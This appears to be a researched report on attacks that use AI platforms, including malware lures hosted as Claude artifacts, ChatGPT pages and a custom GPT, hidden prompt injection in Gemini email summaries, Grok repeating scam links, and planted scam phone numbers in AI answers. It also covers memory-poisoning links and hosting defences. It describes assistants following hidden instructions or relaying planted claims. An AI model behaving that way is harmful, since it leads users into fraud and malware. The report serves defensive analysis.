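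In *From Helper to Adversary*, Tas (2026) described how this might work before knowing of any real case. Tas, a researcher at the security company Eye Security, had read about the December chats and wondered what else people could publish on AI platforms. One answer was interactive web pages, which people can make and share with ChatGPT's canvas feature.

Tas first built a fake login page. It was a poor trap because ChatGPT asked for the visitor's permission before sending anything to an outside server and advised them to refuse if they didn't recognise the request. Tas then built a fake "I'm not a robot" check, disguised as a staff survey. When the visitor ticked the box, the canvas copied a command to the clipboard, and the page explained how to run it. ChatGPT restricted network connections but not clipboard access, which ClickFix needs.

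Google's Gemini covered a shared page with a pop-up warning that someone else had made it, and visitors had to click to continue. ChatGPT showed only a small note at the top. Tas expected most people to leave when they saw Gemini's pop-up and few to notice ChatGPT's note. Both guesses are reasonable, but Tas didn't test them on anyone. Claude refused to make harmful changes to the page's code, though Tas suspected that a persistent attacker could get around this.

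Tas reported the problem to OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding security flaws. OpenAI replied that the report was out of scope because it concerned phishing, not a technical vulnerability. That may be a sensible limit for a bug bounty, but someone at OpenAI still needed to deal with the problem. Four months later, attackers were publishing fake pages on chatgpt.com.

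### February: a Homebrew guide on claude.ai

The first of the four attacks used Claude. AdGuard's *Claude-linked Google ads dupe macOS users into installing malware* describes Google ads aimed at people searching for Homebrew, a free tool that programmers use to install software on Macs. The ads led to a public Claude artifact that looked like an installation guide.

Homebrew's real website also tells people to paste a one-line command that downloads and runs a script, so the request itself wasn't suspicious. The attackers kept the format but swapped in a scrambled command that downloaded malware. AdGuard points out that Homebrew users often have access to their employers' code and servers, so one infected laptop could expose a whole company.

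Reports give different view counts for the guide. AdGuard saw the page's counter at about 10,000 on 11 February and about 21,000 by the time the page came down. Hackread's *Google Ads and Claude AI Abused to Spread MacSync Malware via ClickFix* repeats Moonlock's figure of more than 15,600 for an artifact titled "macOS Secure Command Execution". These are probably readings of the same counter on different days, because the only other artifact for which AdGuard gives a figure had about 4,300 views, too few to match Moonlock's figure. But AdGuard mentions several such pages, so Moonlock may have found a different one.

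Like Trend Micro's visits, these views are not infections. If one view in a hundred led to an infection, the roughly 25,000 views of AdGuard's two pages would mean about 250 infected Macs, but nobody has measured the real rate. Secondhand reports can obscure the difference between views and infections. Anvilogic's *MacSync Infostealer via ClickFix & Claude Artifact Abuse* (2026), which draws on Moonlock's research, reports the 15,600 views as "exposed users" across two versions of the attack.

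Anthropic removed the page 16 hours after AdGuard reported it. Ads can bring in thousands of visitors in that time, even if 16 hours might be quick for a moderation team. AdGuard says it reported the page as soon as it found it. If it found the page on 11 February, about half of the views came afterwards. A similar page was still online when AdGuard published its article. That is harder to excuse, because Anthropic could have searched its own site for similar guides. Anthropic also had the view counts, so it could have noticed the first page before anyone complained.

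Besides hosting the guide used in this attack, Claude at least reproduced it, though the attacker may have supplied the text. AdGuard's main complaint was that putting users' pages on claude.ai itself gives them trust they haven't earned, because most people can't tell them from Anthropic's own.

AdGuard sells an ad blocker and has an interest in making ads look dangerous, but this criticism doesn't depend on its product. However, the cause it proposes may not be the decisive one. On 13 February, AdGuard found the same trick on a subdomain that the note-taking service Evernote reserves for users' pages. The address still included the brand name, which was evidently enough for the attackers.

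### May: an outage notice inside ChatGPT

LLMShare is Push Security's name for attacks that use the sharing features of AI platforms to spread malware. In the version Maharaj reported on 29 May, people searched Google for "chatgpt", or a misspelling such as "cvhatgpt", and clicked an ad that led to chatgpt.com. There they found a notice saying the website was temporarily unavailable because of high traffic and that they should download the desktop app to continue.

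The attacker had published the notice as a web page through ChatGPT's code-rendering feature, which displays the result of code instead of the code. The page's download button led to a copy of OpenAI's download page on another domain, where visitors got a malicious program disguised as "ChatGPT for Desktop".

Two buttons above the notice were signs that it was fake. "Show code" revealed the code that drew the page, and "Remix with ChatGPT" invited visitors to make their own version. A real outage notice would have neither. But visitors would have to know about the rendering feature to realize this. To most people, ChatGPT buttons on a ChatGPT page would look normal, and might even make the notice more convincing. They also had little reason to look for clues, because popular websites do have outages.

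Maharaj argues that this version removed the most obvious warning sign of the earlier attacks, the request to paste a command. That is true for people, but the attackers also gave up the main advantage of ClickFix, and some antivirus tools on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, recognised the downloaded program.

OpenAI's product hosted and rendered the page. Unlike the February guide, the page didn't need the model to write anything, because an attacker can supply the code, as Tas had done by pasting a login page made by Gemini into ChatGPT. A permission prompt for clipboard access would not have stopped LLMShare, which never used the clipboard. A pop-up like Gemini's might have, because visitors would have learned before reading the "outage notice" that a stranger had made it.

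Maharaj found the attack at several of Push Security's customers but does not say how many infections there were or describe any response from OpenAI. Push Security had trouble getting the ads to appear again, probably because the attackers showed them only in certain places or at certain times. Google or OpenAI staff who repeated the search to check a complaint might therefore have seen nothing wrong.

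Attackers seem to have kept using the method through the summer. ThreatCluster's *Malicious Use of ChatGPT Links to Distribute NetSupport RAT* (2026), first posted on 1 September, describes a shared ChatGPT link with a false message about high traffic. This time the message led Windows users to a ClickFix page, which installed a remote-access tool. ThreatCluster collects reports from other websites and doesn't investigate attacks itself, so this is weaker evidence than Maharaj's. It is still plausible because Huntress found attackers using much the same excuse later that month.

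### July: a copy of Anthropic's download page

In July, attackers used a Claude artifact to imitate the page where Anthropic offers its desktop app. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* says that people reached the fake page by searching on Bing, and Notebookcheck adds that the attackers had bought a Bing ad. Microsoft, which owns Bing, therefore sold the ad the year after its own researchers described ClickFix.

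The download button sent visitors to an address that began with "claude.ai", but that was only a subdomain, a label that the owner of any domain can put in front of it. The real domain, registered on 9 May, came after it. From there, visitors went to another site and downloaded SectopRAT without having to paste a command. SectopRAT is a remote access trojan (RAT), malware that lets an attacker control a computer remotely.

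Huntress wrote that the campaign hit more than 29 organisations. TechRadar's *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain* reports at least 29, all on 21 and 22 July. Huntress sees only its own customers, so the true number is probably higher. The artifact had about 7,100 views. This is the only one of the four attacks with figures for both views and victims. If every victim came through the artifact, at least one organisation was affected for every 245 views. The rate for the February guide could have been quite different, since those visitors had to run a command themselves.

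Anthropic's product hosted and rendered the page, and probably generated it too. According to Tas, users can't edit an artifact's code directly and have to ask Claude to change it. If that was still true in July, Claude built a copy of Anthropic's download page with a button that led to someone else's website. Claude's refusal in Tas' experiment might not have helped here, because only the link was harmful and people often have honest reasons to copy a page's design. But Anthropic should find it easier to recognise a copy of its own download page than a copy of another company's.

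Anthropic had removed the artifact by the time Huntress first published its findings on 22 July. But Huntress kept seeing infections from the same download site through August, so the attackers must have had other ways to bring people there.

### Why the notice on the page did so little

The July artifact carried Anthropic's standard notice, "Content is user-generated and unverified." Notebookcheck describes the notice as a short line in the top left corner and the only clue on the page. AdGuard had complained in February that the notice was small, barely visible and missing on phones. Its small size matters much more than its absence on phones, because the malware in both campaigns ran on computers.

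The notice's wording is also weak. A person who thinks they are on Anthropic's download page may not realise that "user-generated", an industry term, means a stranger made the page. "Unverified" leaves unclear what hasn't been verified. "Anthropic did not make this page" would be harder to misread and would contradict what the attackers wanted people to believe. The notice is also the same on every artifact, whether a chart or a page offering a program to install, so regular visitors have little reason to keep reading it.

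The notice may have deterred some visitors, since most of the 7,100 views may not have led to a download. These incidents can't show whether it did, because nobody saw how the same page would have done without a notice. Experiments on warning labels are better evidence. The July attack does show that the notice failed at more than two dozen organisations and that Anthropic was relying on it heavily. Huntress writes that Anthropic did not vet public artifacts beyond showing the notice.

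Requiring a login for newer artifacts, as Anthropic now does, may help more than rewording the notice. In July, anyone could open a public artifact without an account, according to Notebookcheck. An ad that leads to a login screen works poorly because many people will give up there, although someone looking for Claude's desktop app may well already have an account.

### September: a bot called "Plus 5.6"

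The September attack used a custom GPT. Keverenge (2026), in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*, reports that the attackers called it "Plus 5.6" to make it sound official. Plus is one of OpenAI's paid plans, and 5.6 looks like a model version. People who searched Google for "chatgpt" could see a sponsored link to the bot above the ordinary results, according to The News International's *Report reveals fake ChatGPT model hiding malware* (2026).

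The bot replied to everything visitors typed with a "Service Availability Notice". Palmer (2026) reports in *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* that the notice described the model as having limited availability on the "primary domain" and offered a link to a "backup domain". The link led to a Google Sites page that imitated Cloudflare's "prove you're human" test, which appears on many websites. The page told visitors to verify themselves by pasting a command.

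On Windows, the command installed a genuine program signed by Canon that the attackers had set up to load their own code. This gave them a remote access trojan (RAT) that could access the victim's files, screen, webcam and microphone.

News reports gave the number of infections as at least 40. *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (Zorz, 2026) includes a fuller quote from Huntress, which had handled at least 40 incidents that came from the Google Sites page and had confirmed that two of them began with a custom GPT. The others may have begun there too, without leaving enough evidence to prove it, or the attackers may have sent people to the page in other ways. So 40 is a fair minimum for the whole campaign, but not for the infections that began in ChatGPT.

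OpenAI contributed more to this lure than to the LLMShare notice. It hosted the bot and displayed the name, and its model generated the false notice anew for each visitor. The attackers set the answer through the bot's hidden instructions, but OpenAI had a chance to intervene when they published the bot and each time the model replied. A custom GPT that answers every question with the same outage notice and outside link should stand out, and OpenAI knew whether its own service was down.

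The name "Plus 5.6" would have been harder to catch automatically than the names in Doppel's examples of fake custom GPTs. Those posed as other companies, so a list of protected brands might have flagged them. "Plus 5.6" contains neither "OpenAI" nor "ChatGPT", and neither was needed because the website already showed both.

A scan for dangerous commands would not have caught the bot either. Such a scan could have caught the February guide and the shared chats posing as Apple Support, where the command was on the AI company's page. In the LLMShare, July and "Plus 5.6" attacks, the AI company's page contained only a link or button, and the malware or command was elsewhere. To stop these, a provider would have to check where links lead. That is less reliable, since the attacker can show the checker a harmless page, as the LLMShare site did, or change the destination after the check.

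Huntress reported "Plus 5.6" to OpenAI, which had taken it down by 25 September. The attackers soon made another custom GPT, also advertised on Google, that delivered the same RAT by a slightly different method. When Zorz checked on 29 September, the second bot was still online but no longer sent people to the malicious page. Either OpenAI or the attackers could have changed it.

Huntress expected more attacks because the attackers were already working on a new installer. They will need a different way to present it on ChatGPT, because OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs.

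## Assistants steered by planted text while the user is asking

In the attacks described so far, the attacker had to publish a page or bot on the AI company's website and then bring people to it. An attacker who plants text for an assistant to read can skip both steps. Someone asks an ordinary question, and the assistant's answer includes the attacker's phone number or link.

Planted lies may be harder to defend against than planted instructions, known as indirect prompt injection. A provider can train a model to ignore instructions it finds in an email, but an assistant that searches the web has to rely on claims it finds there.

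### A false security warning in Gemini's email summaries

Gemini for Workspace, Google's assistant for email and documents, can summarise an email when the recipient clicks a button. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 10 July 2025) describes how a stranger could add a false security warning to that summary. Figueroa wrote it for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, after a researcher submitted the finding there.

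The sender writes a harmless email and adds an instruction in invisible text, such as white letters on a white background. The recipient sees blank space where the instruction is, but Gemini receives the email's underlying code, including the instruction. When the recipient asks for a summary, Gemini ends it with a warning that someone has compromised their Gmail password and a phone number to call. The email needs no link or attachment, so it contains little that a spam filter would flag.

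The attacker wrote the warning, and Gemini repeated it word for word. If the warning had been visible in the email, the recipient could have seen that it came from an unknown sender. Gemini instead put it in Google's summary, and Google is the company people would expect to warn them about a Gmail password. The "Apple Support" label on the shared Claude chats served a similar purpose, but those readers could see that somebody had shared the page with them.

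This was a demonstration without victims. Google said it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of real attacks using the method, according to TechBriefly (2025). Figueroa rated the social impact as moderate, because attackers could send the email to huge numbers of people but each recipient would still have to ask for a summary and act on it. However, researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and this one worked even though Google had already published countermeasures.

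Criminals have since tried something similar. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that Barracuda, an email security company, had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The emails alone prove only that someone attempted this, since whether it worked depends on the assistant.

Figueroa recommended that providers remove invisible text before the model reads an email, and that security teams at organisations using Gemini check finished summaries for phone numbers, links and urgent security language. Removing invisible text would do little harm to honest senders. Newsletters often contain some, such as the preview line that appears in an inbox, but a summary doesn't need it. Checking the summary would still be useful, because an attacker could put the instruction in visible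 text at the bottom of a long email. Google explains on a help page that attackers may share malicious content with users who then unintentionally refer to it in a prompt, but someone who clicks a summary button probably doesn't think of this as writing a prompt.

### A link that X blocked in advertisements

Scammers used Grok's replies on X to get around the platform's advertising rules. The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025) describes the findings of Nati Tal, head of research at the security company Guardio. X allowed promoted posts to contain only text, images or videos, so the scammers paid to promote videos with adult content and put the malicious link somewhere X did not check.

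In a post of 3 September 2025, quoted by ForkLog, Tal explained that the scammers put the link in the small "From:" field below the video. According to Tal, X did not scan this field for malicious links. The scammers then got Grok to repeat the link in a public reply. ABC7 Chicago's *Cybercriminals using AI on X to lure users into clicking bad links* says they wanted to place a trustworthy-looking link at the top of the conversation.

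The scammers supplied the link, and Grok, the platform's own assistant, made it prominent by posting it in a reply. A person who would not have noticed the "From:" field, or would have distrusted a link from an unknown account, might reasonably trust one from Grok.

This case combines the two routes. The scammers steered Grok themselves, as they would to make a shared chat, but Grok took the link from text planted in a post. The people who saw the reply were scrolling through a conversation in which Grok appeared to have answered someone else's question.

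This was a real attack, though nobody has published a count of the people it harmed. The Hacker News mentions hundreds of thousands of impressions, but X counts an impression each time it displays a promoted post, so one person can account for several. Most people who saw the posts will not have clicked the link in Grok's reply.

X and xAI were already one company by then, and that company sold the advertisement, hosted the post and ran the assistant that repeated the link. In the shared-chat cases, Google had sold the ads and OpenAI or Anthropic had hosted the page, so each could blame the other. X already had a rule against advertisers showing people such links, and it could have applied the same rule to Grok's replies under promoted posts. Tal told X about the problem, according to ForkLog.

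### False customer-service numbers

In the summer of 2025, Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, needed a shuttle to catch a cruise ship in Venice. He searched Google for the cruise line's phone number and called the one that, by his account, appeared in AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows for some searches. According to the Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025), the person who answered knew the prices and pickup points of Royal Caribbean's shuttles and persuaded Rivlin to pay $768. The next day, two fraudulent charges appeared on his credit card. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

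The Post's columnist couldn't see what Rivlin saw on his screen, but other evidence supports Rivlin's account. The columnist and a search analyst, Mike Blumenthal, found that Google and ChatGPT gave the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess.

Scammers had probably planted the number by posting on review sites and message boards that it belonged to a customer-service centre. If enough pages repeat such a claim, Google's systems may treat it as reliable. The trick worked on ordinary search results before AI answers existed, but there people see which website a number comes from and can wonder why a cruise line would publish its phone number on a message board. An AI answer presents the number as a fact and makes its origin much easier to miss.

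Aurascape, a company that sells AI security products, described a larger operation in a press release on 8 December 2025. Scammers had placed pages with false airline phone numbers on hacked government and university websites, and added the numbers to YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. When Aurascape's researchers asked an assistant for the official reservations number of Emirates, it presented a scam number as the official one. It gave the same number for British Airways. AI Overviews showed several false Emirates numbers, along with step-by-step booking instructions.

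Aurascape believed this was the first real campaign in which attackers systematically manipulated web pages to make assistants recommend scam numbers. That is doubtful, because the Post had reported on Rivlin four months earlier. But Aurascape's tests show more clearly what the assistants added. The scammers provided a number surrounded by airline-related text, and the assistants picked it over the real one and put it into a helpful answer, in one case with the word "official".

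The airline scams worked without a planted instruction. Aurascape stresses that nobody had bypassed the models' safeguards and that the models had not invented the numbers. Willison (2024) describes an older case in which someone pasted a phone number into Meta's chatbot and asked whether it was a Facebook help line. The chatbot said it was and claimed that Meta listed it as a support contact. The number belonged to a scammer, but nobody had planted anything. The model made up the confirmation, so the fault was entirely Meta's, whereas the scammers share the fault in the airline cases.

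A phone number planted on a hacked website also gains credibility twice. A search system may rank the page highly because it is on a university's domain, and then the user trusts the number because Google or ChatGPT gave it. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) quotes Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, as saying that AI summaries "launder" misinformation into authoritative answers. The article also suggests that scammers mostly use obscure websites. Both accounts could be right, because a number repeated on many minor sites may look as well supported as one on a single important site.

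The scam was still working in October 2026. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) reported that AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, were presenting scam phone numbers as the official lines of many major travel companies. Couch-Friedman helps travellers in disputes with companies and regularly hears from people who have lost thousands of dollars this way. Complaints to a consumer advocate establish that there are victims, but they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

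One of them, Marcia Hannon, was trying to change flights for six travellers in their 70s and 80s. The Swiss International Air Lines number on their tickets was disconnected, and the airline's chat had 47 people ahead of her. She searched Google, called a number and signed a form that she believed came from the airline. A merchant she had never heard of then charged her card $4,500, which American Express flagged as suspicious. Couch-Friedman describes the number Hannon called as "the number Google displayed". That could mean an ordinary search result, so her case is weaker evidence about AI answers than Rivlin's.

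Google told the Post that AI Overviews were effective at directing people to official numbers for common searches, that it had acted on several of the false numbers and that it was working on rarer queries. OpenAI said that many of the pages behind ChatGPT's false cruise number seemed to have disappeared, and that ChatGPT could take time to update after a website deleted abusive content. That reply leaves the removal of false numbers mainly to the owners of websites that scammers have hacked or spammed, and some owners may not know that the pages exist.

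### Recommendations planted by businesses, and perhaps by criminals

Ordinary companies also plant text for assistants. Microsoft (2026) described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, the prompt included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saved this in its memory, which stores facts about the user between conversations, it could favour the company weeks later when answering an unrelated question.

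Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind among links in email traffic. They came from 31 companies, all real businesses promoting themselves, including one that sells security products. Several of the companies were in health or finance, where biased advice could do serious harm. However, Microsoft's examples of such harm are hypothetical, and it counted attempts rather than successes. How well the attempts worked varied between assistants and over time.

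In this case, the company wrote the text, and the assistant would make it look like an independent opinion. The visitor saw the summary they had asked for. They could have found the extra sentence by reading the whole request or inspecting the link before clicking, but few people do either when they are using a button to avoid reading.

Microsoft lists several protections in its assistant, Copilot, and says that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. One protection, separating the user's instructions from outside content, may not help much against this method, because the link puts the request in the box where the user normally types. Copilot users can view and delete saved memories, but they would first have to suspect a problem. Assistants could instead ask for permission before saving anything from a request that a link had filled in.

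Criminals could use the same buttons to promote a malicious download. The evidence that they have manipulated recommendations comes from a different campaign, the cryptocurrency-mining one that Maharaj mentioned. Microsoft (2026) reported in May that attackers had set up more than 150 malicious domains imitating the websites of free Windows programs, such as HWMonitor, which displays a computer's temperature. People who use such tools often own powerful graphics cards, which are good for mining cryptocurrency. The download contained the real program and a hidden file that gave the attackers remote access to the computer, which they used to install mining software.

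The report begins by saying that people reached the sites through AI chatbots as well as search engines, but the evidence it gives is weaker. Microsoft had seen reports in April that chatbots "may have" directed users there, traffic data that mentioned chatbots, and at least one chatbot answer with links to the malicious sites. It adds that this example doesn't indicate a systemic problem with any particular AI service. The campaign was real, and chatbots probably sent it some victims, but nobody knows how many.

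It also isn't clear that the attackers were aiming at chatbots. They had manipulated search rankings to put their fake sites near the top, and a chatbot searching the web for a download link could have found the sites there without any further effort by the attackers. If so, the chatbot made the same mistake as the search engine. The chatbot's mistake may have been more persuasive, because it gave the user the recommendation they had asked for, whereas a page of search results leaves the choice to the reader.

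### How often assistants pass on bad links

Two companies have measured how often assistants send people to harmful websites. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a November 2026 study by one of them, Podqi. Podqi asked Perplexity, ChatGPT and Gemini questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy their products and which regional websites they had. It classed a site as risky if it impersonated a retailer, revived a defunct one or sold knockoffs. Perplexity included a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%.

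A risky site in an answer does less damage if the assistant warns against it, but only 9% of these answers included a warning. Another 57% recommended the site as a place to shop, and the remaining 34% listed it without comment. ChatGPT warned more often than the other two assistants, in 24% of its answers that included a risky site. That would leave about 6% of all its answers with a risky site and no warning.

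For *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, Netcraft, a company that sells protection against online fraud, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retail brands. The 2,905 answers contained 20,706 links, and about 50 of the answers (1.7%) included a malicious one. Answers averaged seven links each, so a user who was given a malicious link might well have clicked on a safe one instead.

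Netcraft counted only malicious links, while Podqi also counted shops selling knockoffs, so Netcraft's lower rate doesn't mean that the assistants had improved or that Podqi exaggerated. Podqi also included smaller brands and found that scam sites displaced them most often, probably because the web has less genuine information about them. Even a rate of 1.7% matters for bank logins because so many people use these assistants.

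Both percentages measure how often answers went wrong, whatever the cause. They are not rates of indirect prompt injection, since neither company planted anything or checked whether the assistants had obeyed an instruction. To measure injection, a tester would have to put the same instruction into many emails or documents and count how often each model followed it. That rate would apply only to the instructions tested, and an attacker can keep rewriting an instruction until it works.

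*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small experiment of this kind from November 2026. Two versions of an algebra quiz looked the same on the page, but one contained a sixth problem in hidden text. Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, each had to prepare an answer sheet. When given the version with the hidden text, both noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway.

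One quiz can't show how often assistants follow hidden instructions. This instruction was also easy to follow, because the assistants were already solving whatever problems the quiz contained and an extra algebra problem is harmless. They might well have refused to add a false security warning. The experiment does show that current assistants can notice hidden text and still act on it, much as Claude recognised the scam in Moonlock's test and still reproduced it. Noticing hidden text only helps if the assistant then leaves it out or tells the user about it.

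### Who can correct a bad answer

Rivlin never opened any of the pages where scammers had planted the number, so a label on them couldn't have warned him. A better label might have warned someone who opened a shared chat, because that person had clicked on a link to someone else's page. Google's model picked the number from everything it had found and gave it to Rivlin in Google's name. The provider therefore bears more responsibility here than when it only hosts a page, even though it usually can't delete the planted text.

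The providers have not always accepted this. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes a September 2026 study in which three researchers detected attempts to plant false numbers for 374 brands, including airlines and banks. The count includes every brand targeted, whether or not an assistant gave out a false number for it. Google told the researchers that misleading AI-generated information was "out of scope" for its bug bounty programme. In January, OpenAI had given Tas much the same answer about fake pages.

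OpenAI closed the researchers' report as "not reproducible", on the grounds that a model's answers vary from one query to the next. That variation is a reason to test more thoroughly. If ChatGPT gives a scam number one time in ten, an employee who asks once will probably see a correct answer, while thousands of customers may get the scam number. OpenAI could estimate how often this happens by asking the question a hundred times.

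Deleting the planted pages is unlikely to be enough, because the researchers found thousands of new posts a day, and assistants kept using archived copies after the originals were gone. Checking the answer is more promising. Blumenthal and Lily Ray, a search specialist at the marketing firm Amsive, told the Post that Google already has databases of vetted business information and should take phone numbers only from there. Ray also thought people would be safer if Google showed no AI Overviews for these searches. Either change would make Google less helpful for some small businesses, but showing no number does less harm than showing a scammer's number.

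A simpler check would have caught some of the false numbers. A provider could hold back any number its assistant has linked to several competing companies until somebody has checked it. Royal Caribbean and Disney are unlikely to share a customer-service line, and so are Emirates and British Airways.

Google advises running additional searches to confirm a phone number, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Search Summaries Are Being Manipulated by Scammers*. But a second search may find the same fake number, because scammers repeat their numbers on many websites. A company's own website or app is a safer place to look, if it lists the number. Royal Caribbean says its app shows its number, but Rivlin had looked there first and couldn't find it.

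## What Google, GitHub, Discord and other hosts did about the same abuse

Web hosts had to deal with attackers using their names long before AI assistants existed. Until April 2013, GitHub, where programmers store and share code, gave each user's free website an address ending in github.com. Someone with the username "account-security" could have put a fake login page at account-security.github.com and collected the passwords of people who thought they were on GitHub's own site.

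GitHub itself gave this example when it moved its users' websites to a new domain, github.io. It promised that people could now assume any website under github.com was official. Old addresses redirected to the new ones, so honest users didn't have to change their links. GitHub had no evidence that anyone had lost an account through such a page, so the move was a precaution. OpenAI and Anthropic still publish shared chats on their main domains after a year of reported attacks.

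### What separate domains achieved

GitHub also had a technical reason for the move. A website on a github.com subdomain could write cookies for github.com, which GitHub's *Yummy cookies across domains* (2013) calls cookie tossing. A malicious site could have used this to lock visitors out of GitHub.

Google had similar problems. Zalewski (2012), in *Content hosting for the modern web*, wrote that even displaying a user's profile picture was surprisingly risky, partly because browsers were built to tolerate website owners' mistakes. According to a copy of the post on the blog no-te-vacunes (2012), Google first tried to clean uploaded files, but this often failed. One researcher built a program for Flash, then a common browser add-on, using only letters and digits. Google then moved some of the riskiest content to separate domains, most often googleusercontent.com.

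Google's change was meant to contain malicious code, and it did little about misplaced trust. Google still publishes the websites people build with Google Sites under sites.google.com, where Sophos found one of the fake Atlas download pages in November 2025.

GitHub's move addressed both problems, but it didn't end phishing on the service. Phishers had been using github.io since at least mid-2017, according to the security company Proofpoint. An attacker who imitates a bank doesn't need "github.com" in the address, only free hosting that filters will let through. By then, github.io also had its own domain reputation. *The Growing Abuse of GitHub and GitLab in Phishing Campaigns* (Malimban, 2026), a report by the email security company Cofense, notes that security tools may trust a new page there because the domain is so old. The move did make it harder to pass off a website as GitHub's own.

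GitHub's promise covered websites but not files. Users can attach files to comments on a software project, and the link to each file used to contain the names of the project and its owner. Schneier's *Using Legitimate GitHub URLs for Malware* describes how attackers used this to spread malware through links that seemed to belong to a Microsoft project. They didn't have to publish the comment. According to Kaspersky's *Malware lurking in “official” GitHub and GitLab links*, a project's owner could prevent this only by turning off all comments, for six months at most.

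The "Apple Support" label on shared Claude chats had the same flaw, since it was also a trusted name the attacker chose. *Hackers Create Legit Phishing Links With Ghost GitHub, GitLab Comments* (Nelson) quotes Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, who saw the case as evidence that addresses influence trust, though many people think users ignore them.

GitHub seems to have fixed this by removing the project owner's name from upload links. In *Abusing GitHub File Upload Feature via GitHub Comments*, the blogger defr0ggy uploaded a test file and got a link that no longer included the owner. But GitHub also moved some uploads in the opposite direction from its 2013 change. GitLab's bug report *GitHub Import fails to download attachments with new URL format* shows that images once stored on githubusercontent.com now have addresses on github.com.

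### How the Public Suffix List separates one user from another

A separate domain helps filters more if they can also tell its users apart. Two addresses ending in google.com belong to the same company, but google.co.uk and yahoo.co.uk belong to different companies even though both end in co.uk, and a browser can't tell this from the addresses alone. In 2007, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, therefore started the Public Suffix List, a text file of the endings under which different people can have their own names, such as "com" and "co.uk". McQuistin, Snyder and colleagues (2023) counted nearly 9,500 rules in it in *A First Look at the Privacy Harms of the Public Suffix List*.

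Companies can also add domains they own to the Public Suffix List, which is open to anyone who gives subdomains to people who don't trust one another. According to jefftk's *History of the Public Suffix List*, the first such entry, in 2009, was for a service that let Opera browser users run small websites. The list now includes github.io, so browsers treat alice.github.io and bob.github.io as unrelated websites, just as they would two .com domains.

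Browsers mainly needed the Public Suffix List to stop one website from setting cookies for another, but security tools use it too. According to the list's website, some firewalls let an employer allow every address under github.com but reject a rule that allows everything under github.io. An employer can't separate the assistant from shared chats this way, because both are on claude.ai.

Google Safe Browsing, a database of dangerous addresses that Chrome, Firefox and other browsers check, also relies on the list. According to Google's *URLs and Hashing*, the browser looks up as many as 30 combinations of an address's domain and path (the part after the domain). It begins with the shortest domain that the list assigns to a single owner. The table applies these rules to three made-up pages.

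| Page | What the browser looks up | What Google can block |
|---|---|---|
| alice.github.io/login, on a listed domain | alice.github.io/login; alice.github.io/ | The page, or Alice's whole site |
| alice.example.com/login, on an unlisted domain | The same two levels for Alice; example.com/login; example.com/ | The page, Alice's site, or everyone's |
| chatgpt.com/share/123 | chatgpt.com/share/123; chatgpt.com/share/; chatgpt.com/ | The chat, all shared chats, or all of ChatGPT |

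Google can therefore block a malicious shared chat once somebody has found it, but it can't block everything that one user has shared. OpenAI couldn't solve this by adding "/share/" to the Public Suffix List, because the list contains only domain names. The rest of the chat's address doesn't identify the account that shared it, so a filter can't use it to link a new chat to someone who published malware yesterday.

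Domain registration and server location, two other common clues, have the same limitation. On a shared host, they often describe the hosting company rather than the person who made the page. *PhiShark2026* (2026), a dataset for research on phishing websites, leaves free-hosted pages out of its comparisons of both.

*Google Safe Browsing incident* (Selin, 2025) reports that phishers created several sites on subdomains of statichost.eu, a small European web host, over a weekend in September 2025 (second row of the table). Google then flagged the entire domain for about six hours, including honest customers' sites and the company's own homepage. Selin, who founded the company, deleted the phishing sites, moved customers to a separate domain and applied to have that domain added to the list.

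Such a block can also be a mistake. *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous* (Rasmussen, 2025) describes how Google flagged test versions of Immich, a photo-storage program, that Immich's own developers had put online. The warning then appeared on all the project's sites on that domain.

Blocking a whole domain is unfair to the host's other users, but it gives the host a strong reason to remove phishing quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic don't face that pressure, because Google is very unlikely to block all of chatgpt.com or claude.ai over a few malicious pages. Joining the Public Suffix List also removes some of the pressure on a host, because filters can then treat each user's subdomain as a separate site. This is fairer to the other users, but someone else may then have to push the host to remove phishing.

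The list is also fragile. Virtually all browsers use it, but one or two volunteers maintain it, according to *Present and Future of the Public Suffix List* (2023), a paper from the anti-abuse industry group M3AAWG. McQuistin and colleagues examined 273 open-source projects that use the list and found that a quarter contained a fixed copy with no way to update it. The median age of those copies was 825 days. If an AI company moved its users' pages to a newly listed domain, some software would keep treating them all as one website for years.

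### How well filters and hosts caught phishing pages

The best evidence on free hosting comes from *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh, 2022), a university study that the researchers later extended. From November 2022 to May 2023, they followed 31,405 phishing pages on 17 free services, including Google Sites, Weebly and github.io. People had posted links to these pages on Twitter or Facebook. For comparison, the researchers followed the same number of phishing pages on attackers' own domains.

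| Response | Free hosts: share caught | Free hosts: median time | Attackers' own domains: share caught | Attackers' own domains: median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing listed the page | 18% | 6 h 1 min | 74% | 51 min |
| eCrimeX, an industry blocklist, listed it | 33% | 8 h 54 min | 48% | 4 h 26 min |
| The hosting service removed it | 29% | 9 h 43 min | 78% | 3 h 47 min |
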